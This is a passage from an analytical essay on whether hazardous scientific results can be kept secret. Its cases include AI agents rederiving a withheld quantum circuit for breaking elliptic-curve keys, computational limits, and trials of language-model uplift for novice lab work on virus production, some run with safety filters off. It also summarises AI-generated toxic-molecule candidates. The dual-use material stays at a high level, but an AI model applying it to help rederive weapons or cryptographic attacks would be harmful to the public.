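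Gidney expected such secrecy to fail even without the earlier paper. Announcing a solution but refusing to share it attracts attention, and he thought that in such a small field this could multiply the number of people working on the problem by about a hundred. Those people would also know that the problem can be solved. The proof also identified people whom an attacker could threaten or torture for the details. He concluded that researchers should publish openly.

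The timing offers some evidence that knowing such a circuit existed helped others find one. Nobody published a matching circuit in the five months between the optimisation paper and Google's announcement, but Schrottenloher published one within two months of the announcement. However, new techniques often take several months to spread, and someone may have found a matching circuit earlier without publishing it.

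Google had also published a target score, which helped more than knowing only that a better circuit existed. When Schrottenloher's first design matched Google's qubit count but not its gate count, he knew from the published figures that there was room for improvement. Without them, he might reasonably have stopped there.

### The contest and the AI agents

On 30 May, two days before Schrottenloher's paper, the company Eigen Labs started a public contest to design more efficient point-addition circuits, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026). An automatic checker scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates, and lower scores were better. Successful entries became public so that others could build on them. More than 100 people took part, many using general-purpose AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

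The starting circuit scored 10.75 billion, and Google's better circuit scored 2.99 billion. Entrants first improved the original division method, cutting the circuit from 2,715 qubits to about 2,000. They then adopted the technique in Schrottenloher's paper and cut it to 1,168 qubits. By 26 July the best score had fallen to 1.50 billion, about half of Google's.

This progress does not show that AI agents rederived Google's secret. Long and colleagues found no sign in the contest's records that an agent had applied the record-and-replay technique to elliptic curves before Schrottenloher published it. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because the agents had only a few days, few people had joined, and entrants had not yet built good tools for searching the literature. Once the idea was public, the agents implemented and refined it quickly.

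The agents were best at writing code, running many experiments and finding local faults, although they occasionally made larger changes to a design. People chose the goals, supplied specialist knowledge and redirected agents that had stopped making progress. The contest is therefore better evidence that AI can exploit a leaked idea with few resources than that it can find the idea itself. The small models in Zhao and colleagues' tests showed a similar gap between exploiting an idea and finding one.

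The scores also exaggerate the contest's lead over Google. Contest circuits received one of the two points as ordinary data, but in Google's version of the attack the circuit must use quantum data to select that point from a table. When Long and colleagues adapted the July circuit to do this, its score rose to 1.96 billion, still about a third below Google's. The adapted circuit failed on about 0.19% of inputs, which gives a roughly 5% chance of at least one failure over 28 additions if the errors behave as they did in testing. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026), which draws on the contest's work, points out that designers must limit the effect of such failures on a complete attack.

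The contest had some connection to Google's project, since Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both papers. But Schrottenloher's public paper explains where the key idea came from, so there is no need to assume a leak.

The strongest claim for AI came from the company doubleAI, which said its AI system WarpSpeed had designed a circuit with 1,205 qubits and 993,181 Toffoli gates, for a score of 1.20 billion, according to Quantum Zeitgeist. The two researchers on the project reportedly lacked deep expertise in quantum computing and relied on the AI. The company also withheld its circuit and released a zero-knowledge proof.

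No outside group appears to have published a check of WarpSpeed's circuit or of doubleAI's account of who did what. Even if both are accurate, WarpSpeed started after Schrottenloher and the contest entrants had made good designs public, so it improved on a known result rather than rediscovering a secret one. The contest's best score was 1.49 billion when doubleAI made its claim. A later public entry used a new division method to reach 1.26 billion, within about 5% of doubleAI's figure. Withholding the circuit again gave its owners only a small lead, although the two designs may have little in common.

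The table compares the circuits for a single point addition.

| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.70 million | 3.17 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 million | 2.99 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 million | 2.85 billion |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 million | 2.69 billion |
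| Contest, 26 July | 1,151 | 1.30 million | 1.50 billion |
| Contest, adapted to the full attack | 1,162 | 1.68 million | 1.96 billion |
| Contest, later entry | 1,321 | 0.95 million | 1.26 billion |
| WarpSpeed, company claim | 1,205 | 0.99 million | 1.20 billion |

Schrottenloher's figures leave out the table lookups, which would add 16 qubits and about 200,000 gates to each of his circuits.

### An easy secret to find again

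The hard part of reproducing Google's result was deriving it, and a candidate circuit was easy to check. Schrottenloher could simulate his circuit on 10,000 random inputs with an ordinary computer, and the contest's checker let agents try thousands of changes and discard the failures. Someone trying to rederive a dangerous result in biology would usually have no such checker and no published score to aim for.

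The people looking for the circuit were also skilled and had good reasons to try. Schrottenloher had already co-written a paper on reducing the qubits needed for the same attack, and cryptocurrency developers wanted to know how soon their systems would be at risk. A suppressed result in a neglected field would probably stay secret longer if its holders never mentioned it. Nobody publicly matched Gidney's discovery in the about ten months before Google announced it. One case is also not enough to estimate the yearly rediscovery rate in the survival formula, especially a case that became well known partly because secrecy failed.

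It is harder to judge whether the delay was worthwhile. Nobody could have misused the circuits during those two months because no existing quantum computer could run the attack. If Google mainly wanted to warn people without immediately releasing the design, even a short delay may have served its purpose. But the warning came from the published figures, not from withholding the circuits. To stop an attacker from using the design, Google would have had to keep it secret until a suitable machine existed or the vulnerable systems had been replaced.

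Openness also helped defenders. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argued that Schrottenloher's circuits gave security teams figures they could reproduce and use with confidence. The cryptographers Aaronson consulted had likewise told him that publishing was the right course. Their advice suits a threat that defenders can remove by changing their systems before the attack becomes possible. A two-month delay would be worth more if a result were usable at once and had no defence, but the delay would still be short.

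## Results that may be too costly to compute

Schrottenloher matched Google's circuit with one good idea and an ordinary computer. Other results may also follow from public science but require more computation than anyone can carry out. Such a result, if hazardous, would stay contained even if AI systems reasoned better than people, because better reasoning does not always shorten a calculation.

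### Finding an answer and checking one

A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but slow to find, but nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for solving one would give a fast method for solving everything in NP.

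If P and NP differ, no fast method can solve every case of an NP-hard problem exactly. A fast method might still solve most cases, or come close to the best answer. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, but a fast method can guarantee a route at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that a detour through another city is never shorter than the direct road. An approximate answer is often good enough for someone who wants to use a result.

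The computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds we might live in, which differ in how hard problems are in the worst case and in typical cases. Nobody has proved which one is ours. *The Observer World* (2026) restates the definitions. In the easiest world, computers can solve every NP problem quickly. In Heuristica, hard cases exist but are rare. In Pessiland, typical cases are hard too, but there are no one-way functions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard, on average, to reverse, as multiplying two large primes appears to be. Minicrypt has one-way functions, and Cryptomania has public-key cryptography as well.

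Decades of successful encryption are weak evidence that scientific findings are hard to derive. Encryption is safe only if one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone who makes a key picks the answer first and builds the problem around it, so they know the answer with almost no computation, while everyone else faces a long search. A scientist can't start from the answer, because the problem already exists in nature.

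One theorem connects cryptography with something like science. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions, which encryption requires, exist exactly when a particular problem is "mildly" hard on average. The problem is to find the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data within a time limit. Mildly hard means that every fast method gets at least a small share of strings wrong. The problem resembles a scientist's search for the simplest workable explanation of some observations, so if encryption works, no fast method can find the shortest explanation for every set of data. But the theorem is compatible with a method that succeeds on most data, and it doesn't identify which scientific questions are hard.

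### The cost of simulating molecules

Chemistry has a public theory, but some of its calculations require too much computation to carry out. The Schrödinger equation, known since 1926, describes how the electrons in a molecule or material behave, and its solutions determine most chemical properties. Because every electron repels every other, a computer has to solve the equation for all of them together. titotal, the computational physicist who criticised the falling-apple argument, gives the example of table salt, whose basic unit has 28 electrons. If a computer divides space into just ten points in each direction, it has to store 10^84 numbers to describe those electrons, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

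The computation the exact method needs grows factorially with the size of the system, which makes the method infeasible for all but the smallest molecules, according to *DDCCNet* (2026). Chemists therefore use approximations. The standard accurate approximation, coupled cluster theory, first treats each electron as if it were affected only by the average of the others, then adds corrections for small groups of electrons that move in response to one another. Its most popular version, CCSD(T), calculates the corrections for one and two electrons fully and estimates those for three. It often comes within about one kilocalorie per mole of experiment, a standard that chemists call chemical accuracy.

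The computing time for CCSD(T) grows as the seventh power of the system's size (*Coupled Cluster con MōLe* (2026)), so doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. A calculation that takes an hour for one molecule would take about five days for a molecule twice as large and over 1,100 years for one ten times as large. Calculating the three-electron corrections fully raises the power to eight, so doubling the size multiplies the time by 256. Chemists can use such high-accuracy versions only for a very limited range of sizes (*Selected Coupled Cluster Guided by Selected Configuration Interaction* (2026)).

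These powers describe the general method, and many real molecules are easier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, pointed out that electrons mostly affect their neighbours. For many molecules, a version of coupled cluster that uses this fact needs computation that grows only in proportion to the molecule's size. In their tests on chains of carbon atoms, the error per carbon stayed the same as the chains grew. Materials whose electrons are too interdependent for a simple starting picture remained difficult. Lee and colleagues found no evidence so far that quantum computers have an exponential advantage across chemistry in general, so quantum computers may not remove that difficulty.

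The FeMo-cofactor is a cluster containing eight metal atoms, the part of an enzyme where bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Researchers had suggested that simulating it was beyond ordinary computers, and it became a standard target for quantum ones. One earlier attempt on the usual model had an estimated error of about 63 kilocalories per mole. In January 2026, Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy*, used ordinary computers to estimate the model's lowest energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole. They realised that the lowest-energy states are mostly simple, and that the difficulty is in working out which of the many candidates is lowest. They started from 78,750 arrangements of electrons, discarded most of them with quick calculations and used more demanding methods only on the rest.

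The most demanding calculations took about 2.8 million processor-core hours, which would cost roughly $110,000 at an assumed price of 4 cents an hour. Zhai and colleagues estimated that reaching the same accuracy by brute force, without extrapolating from less demanding runs, would take about 4 billion core hours, nearly 1,500 times more. Their extrapolation has no formal theory behind it, although two very different methods agreed closely. The model also simplifies the real cluster, and finding its lowest energy is only a first step towards explaining how the enzyme works. Even so, the calculation succeeded on ordinary computers because people understood the problem's structure better, and AI systems could plausibly supply more insights of that kind.

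### Whether the limits bind a superintelligence

In a follow-up to the essay on the apple, titotal argued that a superintelligence would face the same limits as everyone else. The main example is the band gap, a range of energies that electrons in a material cannot have, which determines the colour of an LED. The computing time for one quick approximation grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and the time for a more accurate one grows as the fourth power. In titotal's illustration, a supercomputer modelling 100 electrons needs one minute for the quick method and 100 minutes for the accurate one. For 10,000 electrons, the quick method takes two years and the accurate one takes 19,000. The quick method often underestimates the band gap by a factor of two or more, while the accurate one is wrong by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. No existing method can guarantee an error below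 1% for every material.

A superintelligence might find better approximations. titotal replied that how accurate a computer can be in a limited time is a mathematical question, and that intelligence cannot change the answer. That is right, but nobody knows the answer for this problem, as titotal accepts. Existing methods put an upper limit on how much computation a calculation needs, but nobody has proved that a better method couldn't use less.

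The essay then considers a scenario in which a superintelligence designs self-replicating machines and kills everyone after very few experiments. titotal guessed that there was an over 99% chance that at least one of the plan's five steps would take too much computation, but did not estimate the complexity of any step. A commenter objected that people preparing for an adversary smarter than themselves should plan for the least convenient case, in which it finds a way round. This is sensible advice for a defender, but it isn't evidence that a way round exists, so it cannot show that permanent containment is impossible.

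titotal's argument is also weaker against rederivation than against that plan. The plan fails if any of several predictions is badly wrong. Someone rederiving a suppressed result may need only one candidate that works, and may be able to test several. Physicists already search for new materials this way, as titotal describes. They use a rough simulation to discard about 90% of the candidates, run slower ones on the rest, and make the last few in a laboratory. Four rounds that each discard 90% would reduce 100,000 candidates to ten.

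### Protein folding

Protein folding is the main reason to doubt that computational hardness protects secrets. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Crescenzi, Goldman and colleagues proved in *On the Complexity of Protein Folding* (1998) that finding the best fold is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP, even in a model where the chain has only two kinds of link and lies on a flat grid. Simulating the physics of real proteins also took too much computation, even for proteins of moderate size.

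In 2020 AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted most of the protein structures in a blind test called CASP about as accurately as experiments measure them. CASP uses structures that laboratories have recently measured but not published, so it tests whether withheld results can be rederived, as First Proof does, but with measurements instead of proofs. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms for the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

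The theorem concerns the worst cases, so AlphaFold did not disprove it. Natural proteins usually settle into a single shape, while randomly assembled chains of amino acids generally don't. *Computational complexity of the landscape I*, a physics paper, attributes this difference to evolution, which has selected the easy cases because organisms whose proteins fail to fold properly tend to die out. AlphaFold had to learn only the patterns in the proteins that evolution had selected.

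Many hazardous results have probably been through a similar selection. A molecule that took a million years to reach its active shape would be useless to a living cell or an attacker. Anything that works reliably must depend on physical processes that finish quickly, so typical hazards should be easier to compute than a hardness proof suggests. This is only a tendency, because computers can't always efficiently simulate processes that happen quickly in nature. Salt crystals form easily, for example, but their exact equation still can't be solved in practice.

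AlphaFold avoided an intractable calculation by learning from decades of other people's experiments. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held more than 170,000 protein structures at the time (*Structural biology*). Each structure had taken months or years of work. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*, a paper about the archive's European branch, cites an estimate that repeating all the experiments would cost about $19 billion, and adds that AlphaFold would have been impossible without them.

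The same approach has done much worse where measurements are scarce. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reviews the 2024 round of CASP. For most single proteins, predictions were as close to experiment as measurement error allows. For RNA, nearly all predictions were poor unless researchers had already measured a similar structure, and AI methods did no better than traditional ones. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think this is probably because the archive contains far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins, though RNA may be harder to predict for physical reasons.

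Knowing that the general problem is NP-hard gives the holder of a secret little assurance that others can't rederive it. It matters more whether many solved examples of the same kind are public.

### When a costly result becomes affordable

Falling prices can also put a calculation within reach when nobody finds a better method. Suppose a calculation costs *g* times what someone can pay, and each year a dollar buys *m* times as much of it as the year before. The person can afford it after

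years = ln(*g*) ÷ ln(*m*)

The right value of *m* depends on what the person is paying for. For chips, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. The estimate uses manufacturers' peak figures, so gains on real tasks may differ. With *m* = 1.49, a 128-fold gap takes 4.85 ÷ 0.40, or about 12 years, to close. A chemist with a fixed budget who uses CCSD(T) would have to wait that long to double the size of molecule they can study, which is growth of about 6% a year. The computation an exact method needs can double with every small addition to the system, in which case the chemist would gain one such addition every 1.7 years at the same rate of progress.

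AI prices have fallen faster. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests from April 2024 to November 2025. For the best-value models, that price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a rate that would close a 128-fold gap in two to three years.

A 128-bit search is far larger. It means trying up to 2^128 possibilities, about as many steps as an ordinary computer would need to work out a bitcoin owner's private key. By Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2025, $1 million worth of chips can perform about 4 × 10^25 bit operations in a year. Even if each guess took only 1,000 operations, which is generous to the searcher, the full search would cost about 8 million billion times the searcher's budget. The last row of the table instead assumes a searcher who can afford only one guess.

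| Cost gap | Chips, 49% a year | AI prices, 5× a year | AI prices, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128-fold | 12 years | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 17 years | 4 years | 3 years |
| 128-bit search, from $1 million of chips | 92 years | 23 years | 16 years |
| 128-bit search, from a single guess | 222 years | 55 years | 39 years |

Only the chip column applies to a brute-force search or a simulation that uses a fixed method. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms for AI models, and the rest to cheaper chips and stronger competition between sellers. An AI model that answers a chemistry question for a tenth of the price does not reduce the number of steps in a coupled cluster calculation. The AI columns apply to derivations whose main expense is reasoning, such as reading papers and trying different lines of proof.

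Even for reasoning, the price falls only once some model can do the work. The cost of running the most advanced models on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. The rate of decline is also uncertain. On one science test, the price of matching the highest-scoring group of models fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better algorithms account for a 3.22-fold decline a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. Across that interval, better algorithms alone would take about 2.5 to 11 years to close a 128-fold gap.

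Physical limits on energy use rule out the longest extrapolations of falling chip prices. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules. If a computer erased only one bit per guess, a 128-bit search would still need about 270 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $27 billion at 10 cents each. The trend in chip prices implies that $1 million would be enough after 92 years, but the electricity alone would cost about 27,000 times that. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, could in principle use less energy, but they remain experimental.

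The same floor will limit how far AI prices can fall. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that current AI hardware uses 10^19 to 10^20 times the theoretical minimum energy for each token, which is a word or part of a word. This overstates the room for improvement, because a model performs billions of operations to produce each token. But even if engineers could reach that minimum, energy savings that cut the price tenfold every year would get them there in about 20 years, and the bottom row of the table requires 39 years.

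The formula also does not account for sudden improvements in method. The 1,500-fold saving that Zhai and colleagues made by extrapolating equals about 18 years of progress in chips. Shor's method changes the 128-bit example even more, because a large enough quantum computer could use it to find the key. The formula therefore estimates when a known method will become affordable if prices keep falling, but a better method could arrive sooner.

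### What the discoverer paid

A suppressed result differs from an arbitrary hard problem because someone has already found it. The discoverer's effort was therefore enough to reach it, at least from the knowledge and equipment they had. If three people found the result by thinking for a year, no computational barrier will stop an AI system that can reason as well as they did. If their work cost $1 million and an AI system could repeat it for the same price, an outsider with $1,000 could afford to do so three or four years later if the AI price trend continued.

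Rederiving a result may take less work than discovering it did, as with the Nth Country physicists' paper design, because later researchers have newer science and may know that the result exists. Anyone estimating how long computational hardness will protect a secret should therefore treat the work that went into the original discovery as a rough upper limit on what an outsider would need, unless there is a specific reason to think the outsider would need more.

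Rederiving a result can cost far more than discovering it did if the discoverer was lucky. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each spend $1 million testing a different idea, and one idea works. The successful laboratory spent $1 million, but an outsider who tried the ideas in random order would spend about $500 million on average. Anyone trying to contain the result should therefore estimate the cost of the whole search, including other people's failures. This is difficult if the discovery was an accident, because nobody planned the search and nobody knows how many similar accidents led nowhere. Secrets whose maker chose the answer first, such as encryption keys, are an extreme case, since making one takes almost no computation but finding it can be practically impossible.

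A result that took exceptional computation is also protected, but only temporarily unless physical limits keep the calculation out of reach. If a government used a national supercomputer for a year, few others could repeat the work immediately. But an organisation with a thousandth of the government's budget could afford the same calculation after about 17 years of progress in chips, or sooner if somebody found a better method. An AI system that is good at reasoning but has little computing power would be most useful for finding such a method.

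The discoverer may also have spent money on experiments. A chemist who makes a compound and measures it gets the answer without solving the equation. The chemist's spending shows that someone with a laboratory can afford the result, but an outsider with only a computer might face a calculation that nobody could finish.

Computational hardness offers the most protection to results that nobody has reached, because no earlier success shows that the computation is feasible. If an AI system reaches one, the amount of computation it used will be the first evidence of how much others would need.

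## Experiments and practical skill as barriers

Another reply to the case against permanent containment is that a correct derivation is not yet a capability anyone can use. This reply is based on the practical demands of experiments, which can replace calculations that no computer could finish, but only for someone who has a laboratory and knows how to use it.

Suppose a reader of the public literature works out that one of five new alloys should make an unusually light turbine blade. Someone still has to test all five to find out which one. Casting the metal without cracks also takes practice, a furnace and the right ingredients. An outsider who relies on reasoning alone may therefore lack the measurements needed to choose between candidate answers, the tacit skill, or the materials and equipment.

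If a result depends on missing measurements, it is data-bound and P1 is false. If only skill or materials are missing, only the word "use" in P4 is in doubt. One publication can give everyone a missing measurement at once, but each new group has to acquire its own skill and buy its own materials.

### Candidates that nobody has tested

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, published in 2022 by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, shows how quickly software can produce candidate toxic molecules. Urbina's company used AI to design possible medicines and predict their toxicity. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, the researchers had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it listed about 40,000 that scored above the threshold they had chosen. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in the training data.

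The software had therefore rederived some known results without a laboratory. But the researchers could recognise those results only because public databases already listed the compounds, which chemists had made and measured long before. The researchers made none of the other molecules and did not investigate whether anyone could, so those remained predictions. Software has improved since 2022, but an outsider who could not test the molecules would benefit from a shorter, more accurate list and not much from a longer one.

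### Skill that instructions leave out

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi used interviews with weapon designers to argue that designing a bomb depends on judgement that people learn from experienced colleagues and from tests. If designers retired without training successors, their documents would not be enough, and a later generation would have to partly reinvent the weapon. The Nth Country Experiment suggests that beginners can recover much of the design knowledge by themselves, but its physicists never had to build anything.

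In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of whether AI can supply practical skill. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff taught them safety but no techniques, and they had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

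The participants attempted five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. The researchers treated three tasks as the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

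Because so few people finished, the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1 and lower values, so access may have had no effect or made success less likely. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

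The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the people who had them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others. Those with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the group with language models. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

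The trial is good evidence that most beginners failed even with a well-equipped laboratory and the best AI models of mid-2025, but weaker evidence that the models made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. The actual rates were much lower, which left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

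The trial was also easier than a real project in some ways, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks. However, the models are now more than a year old, and participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

The need for tacit skill may also be a much weaker barrier to some steps than experts expect. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells. The researchers had thought this would be hard to learn without a teacher, because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells.

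Beginners gained much more from AI when the whole task took place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. On one coding task, their average score rose from 0.167 to 0.778, but on a long written exercise about virology, the models made no clear difference. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they used different tasks, but it fits the idea that language models supply knowledge more easily than practical skill.

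### Predicting how an experiment will turn out

An AI system that could predict the results of experiments would let an outsider do fewer of them. Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues measured this ability in neuroscience with a test called BrainBench, described in *Large Language Models Surpass Human Experts in Predicting Neuroscience Results* (2024). Each question gave two versions of a published abstract, one with altered results, and the test-taker had to pick the original. Language models chose correctly 81.4% of the time on average, compared with 63.4% for 171 human experts. Random guessing would score 50%.

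Choosing between two answers is much easier than finding the right one among many. If only one of 1,000 candidates were true, a model that picks the true answer over a false one 81.4% of the time would rank it about 187th on average. At the human experts' rate it would rank about 367th, and in a random order about 500th. This assumes that the false candidates are as hard to spot as the altered abstracts. Someone who tested candidates in the model's order would run nearly two-thirds fewer experiments than someone who tested them in random order, but would still have many to run.

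In some parts of biology, AI predictions have not beaten very simple rules. *Deep-Learning-Based Gene Perturbation Effect Prediction Does Not Yet Outperform Simple Linear Baselines* (Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models that predict how the activity of a cell's genes changes when scientists alter one or two of them. For pairs of genes, none of the models did better than adding together the effects measured for each gene separately. The models were also poor at finding pairs with a surprising combined effect, which would have been the main reason to use them.

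Those were specialised models trained on data from cells, so general language models might do better or worse. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,125 questions based on real research projects. The best scores in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics ranged from 60% to 75%, although GPT-5 scored 86% on a standard science quiz. Within chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule but 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) data.

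The leading models also tended to do badly on the same kinds of problem, and often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions. For an outsider choosing between candidates, asking several models is therefore a poor substitute for measurement, because they could all make the same mistake.

These scores are from 2025, and later models can do some laboratory analysis well. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 raw NMR data and other measurements from a contract laboratory. The model finished two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and estimated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. Measuring purity is easier than identifying an unknown molecule, so this result does not show that later models have overcome the weakness Song and colleagues found. The model also relied on a laboratory to make the compounds and take the measurements.

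The same announcement gives stronger evidence that AI can reduce the number of experiments. Claude designed proteins to bind to chosen target proteins, and Anthropic said the designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories tested the designs, but that Anthropic reported the results itself. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that the designs bound only weakly to one synthetic protein.

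If designs usually work after a few attempts, testing becomes a short final check rather than a long search. Protein design is a favourable case because AI can learn from decades of published measurements, as AlphaFold did.

### Laboratories where AI plans the work

An automated laboratory could supply measurements and replace some of the skill that Hong and colleagues' participants lacked. In 2015, before today's language models, *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* described a "Robot Scientist" called Eve. Eve screened chemical compounds, used the results to predict which others might work, and tested those. Its tests showed that a compound known for its effects on cancer also blocks an enzyme in a malaria parasite.

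An automated laboratory can still reach wrong conclusions. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured the products with X-rays. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and argued in 2024 that none of the materials was new. They thought the software had misread many of the X-ray patterns. An outsider who relied on a similar laboratory could believe that a derivation had succeeded when it had failed.

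More recent systems use a general-purpose language model to plan experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find a cheaper way of making a protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and OpenAI said the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. The search suited automation because every experiment followed the same basic procedure and produced a number that the model could try to improve. People still had to prepare and load the materials.

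By late 2026 an agent had also operated on a live animal. *AI agent closes the lab loop with a gene therapy in a mouse* (Linford, 2026) describes how an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 chose one of 19 gene therapies for an epileptic mouse, calculated where in the brain to inject it, and carried out the injection. The agent stopped when the equipment had an error. This was only a demonstration on one mouse, and somebody had to provide the animal, the therapies and the machine.

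Researchers disagree about how soon robots could replace a trained person. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Yuval Elani of Imperial College London says robotics is not close to handling the awkward one-off tasks that a good student does almost instinctively. His view fits the successes so far, which mostly involved standard procedures on expensive equipment. The need for tacit skill is therefore a stronger barrier to results that require an unusual technique than to those an ordinary automated laboratory could produce. That barrier will weaken as robots become able to do more.

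### The dispute over an enzyme system

A dispute in September 2026 showed how much can remain unknown after AI makes a biological discovery. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists have adapted to edit genes.

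*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Anthropic's researchers had Claude look for new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Claude searched databases containing 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates, and narrowed them to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

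Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described the same system. His group had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre told CNN that he could not show that Anthropic had deliberately taken the work. He thought information about it might have reached the model through training. He found it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists had used more prior knowledge and given Claude more direction than the announcement suggested. Anthropic denied the accusation.

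The difference matters for containment. If the group's findings reached Claude through Mestre's account, the episode was a leak. If Claude found the pattern independently, it rederived an unpublished result in less than a day, although the group's four years of work presumably involved much more than noticing a pattern. If experts guided the search closely, the case is better evidence of what skilled people can do with AI than of what AI can do for a beginner. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists.

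Yoon and colleagues say records of the agents' work show Claude recognising the repeats as it read the DNA directly. This supports the claim that Claude noticed the pattern itself, but something in its training data could still have made it more likely to do so, and outsiders cannot inspect that data.

None of these explanations settles what the enzyme system does. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* reports that Anthropic's team first examined data from an experiment other researchers had published in 2022 and found that the repeats produce many small RNA molecules during an infection. The team then put the repeats into *E. coli* and again detected small RNA molecules. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, that it uses those molecules, or that the system can edit genes.

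A search of existing sequences was therefore enough to find the system, and published data provided the first test of it. Learning what the system does still requires new experiments. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge". A government that wanted to suppress such a finding would have a better chance of keeping the system's function secret than its existence.

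### Why experiments are easier to watch

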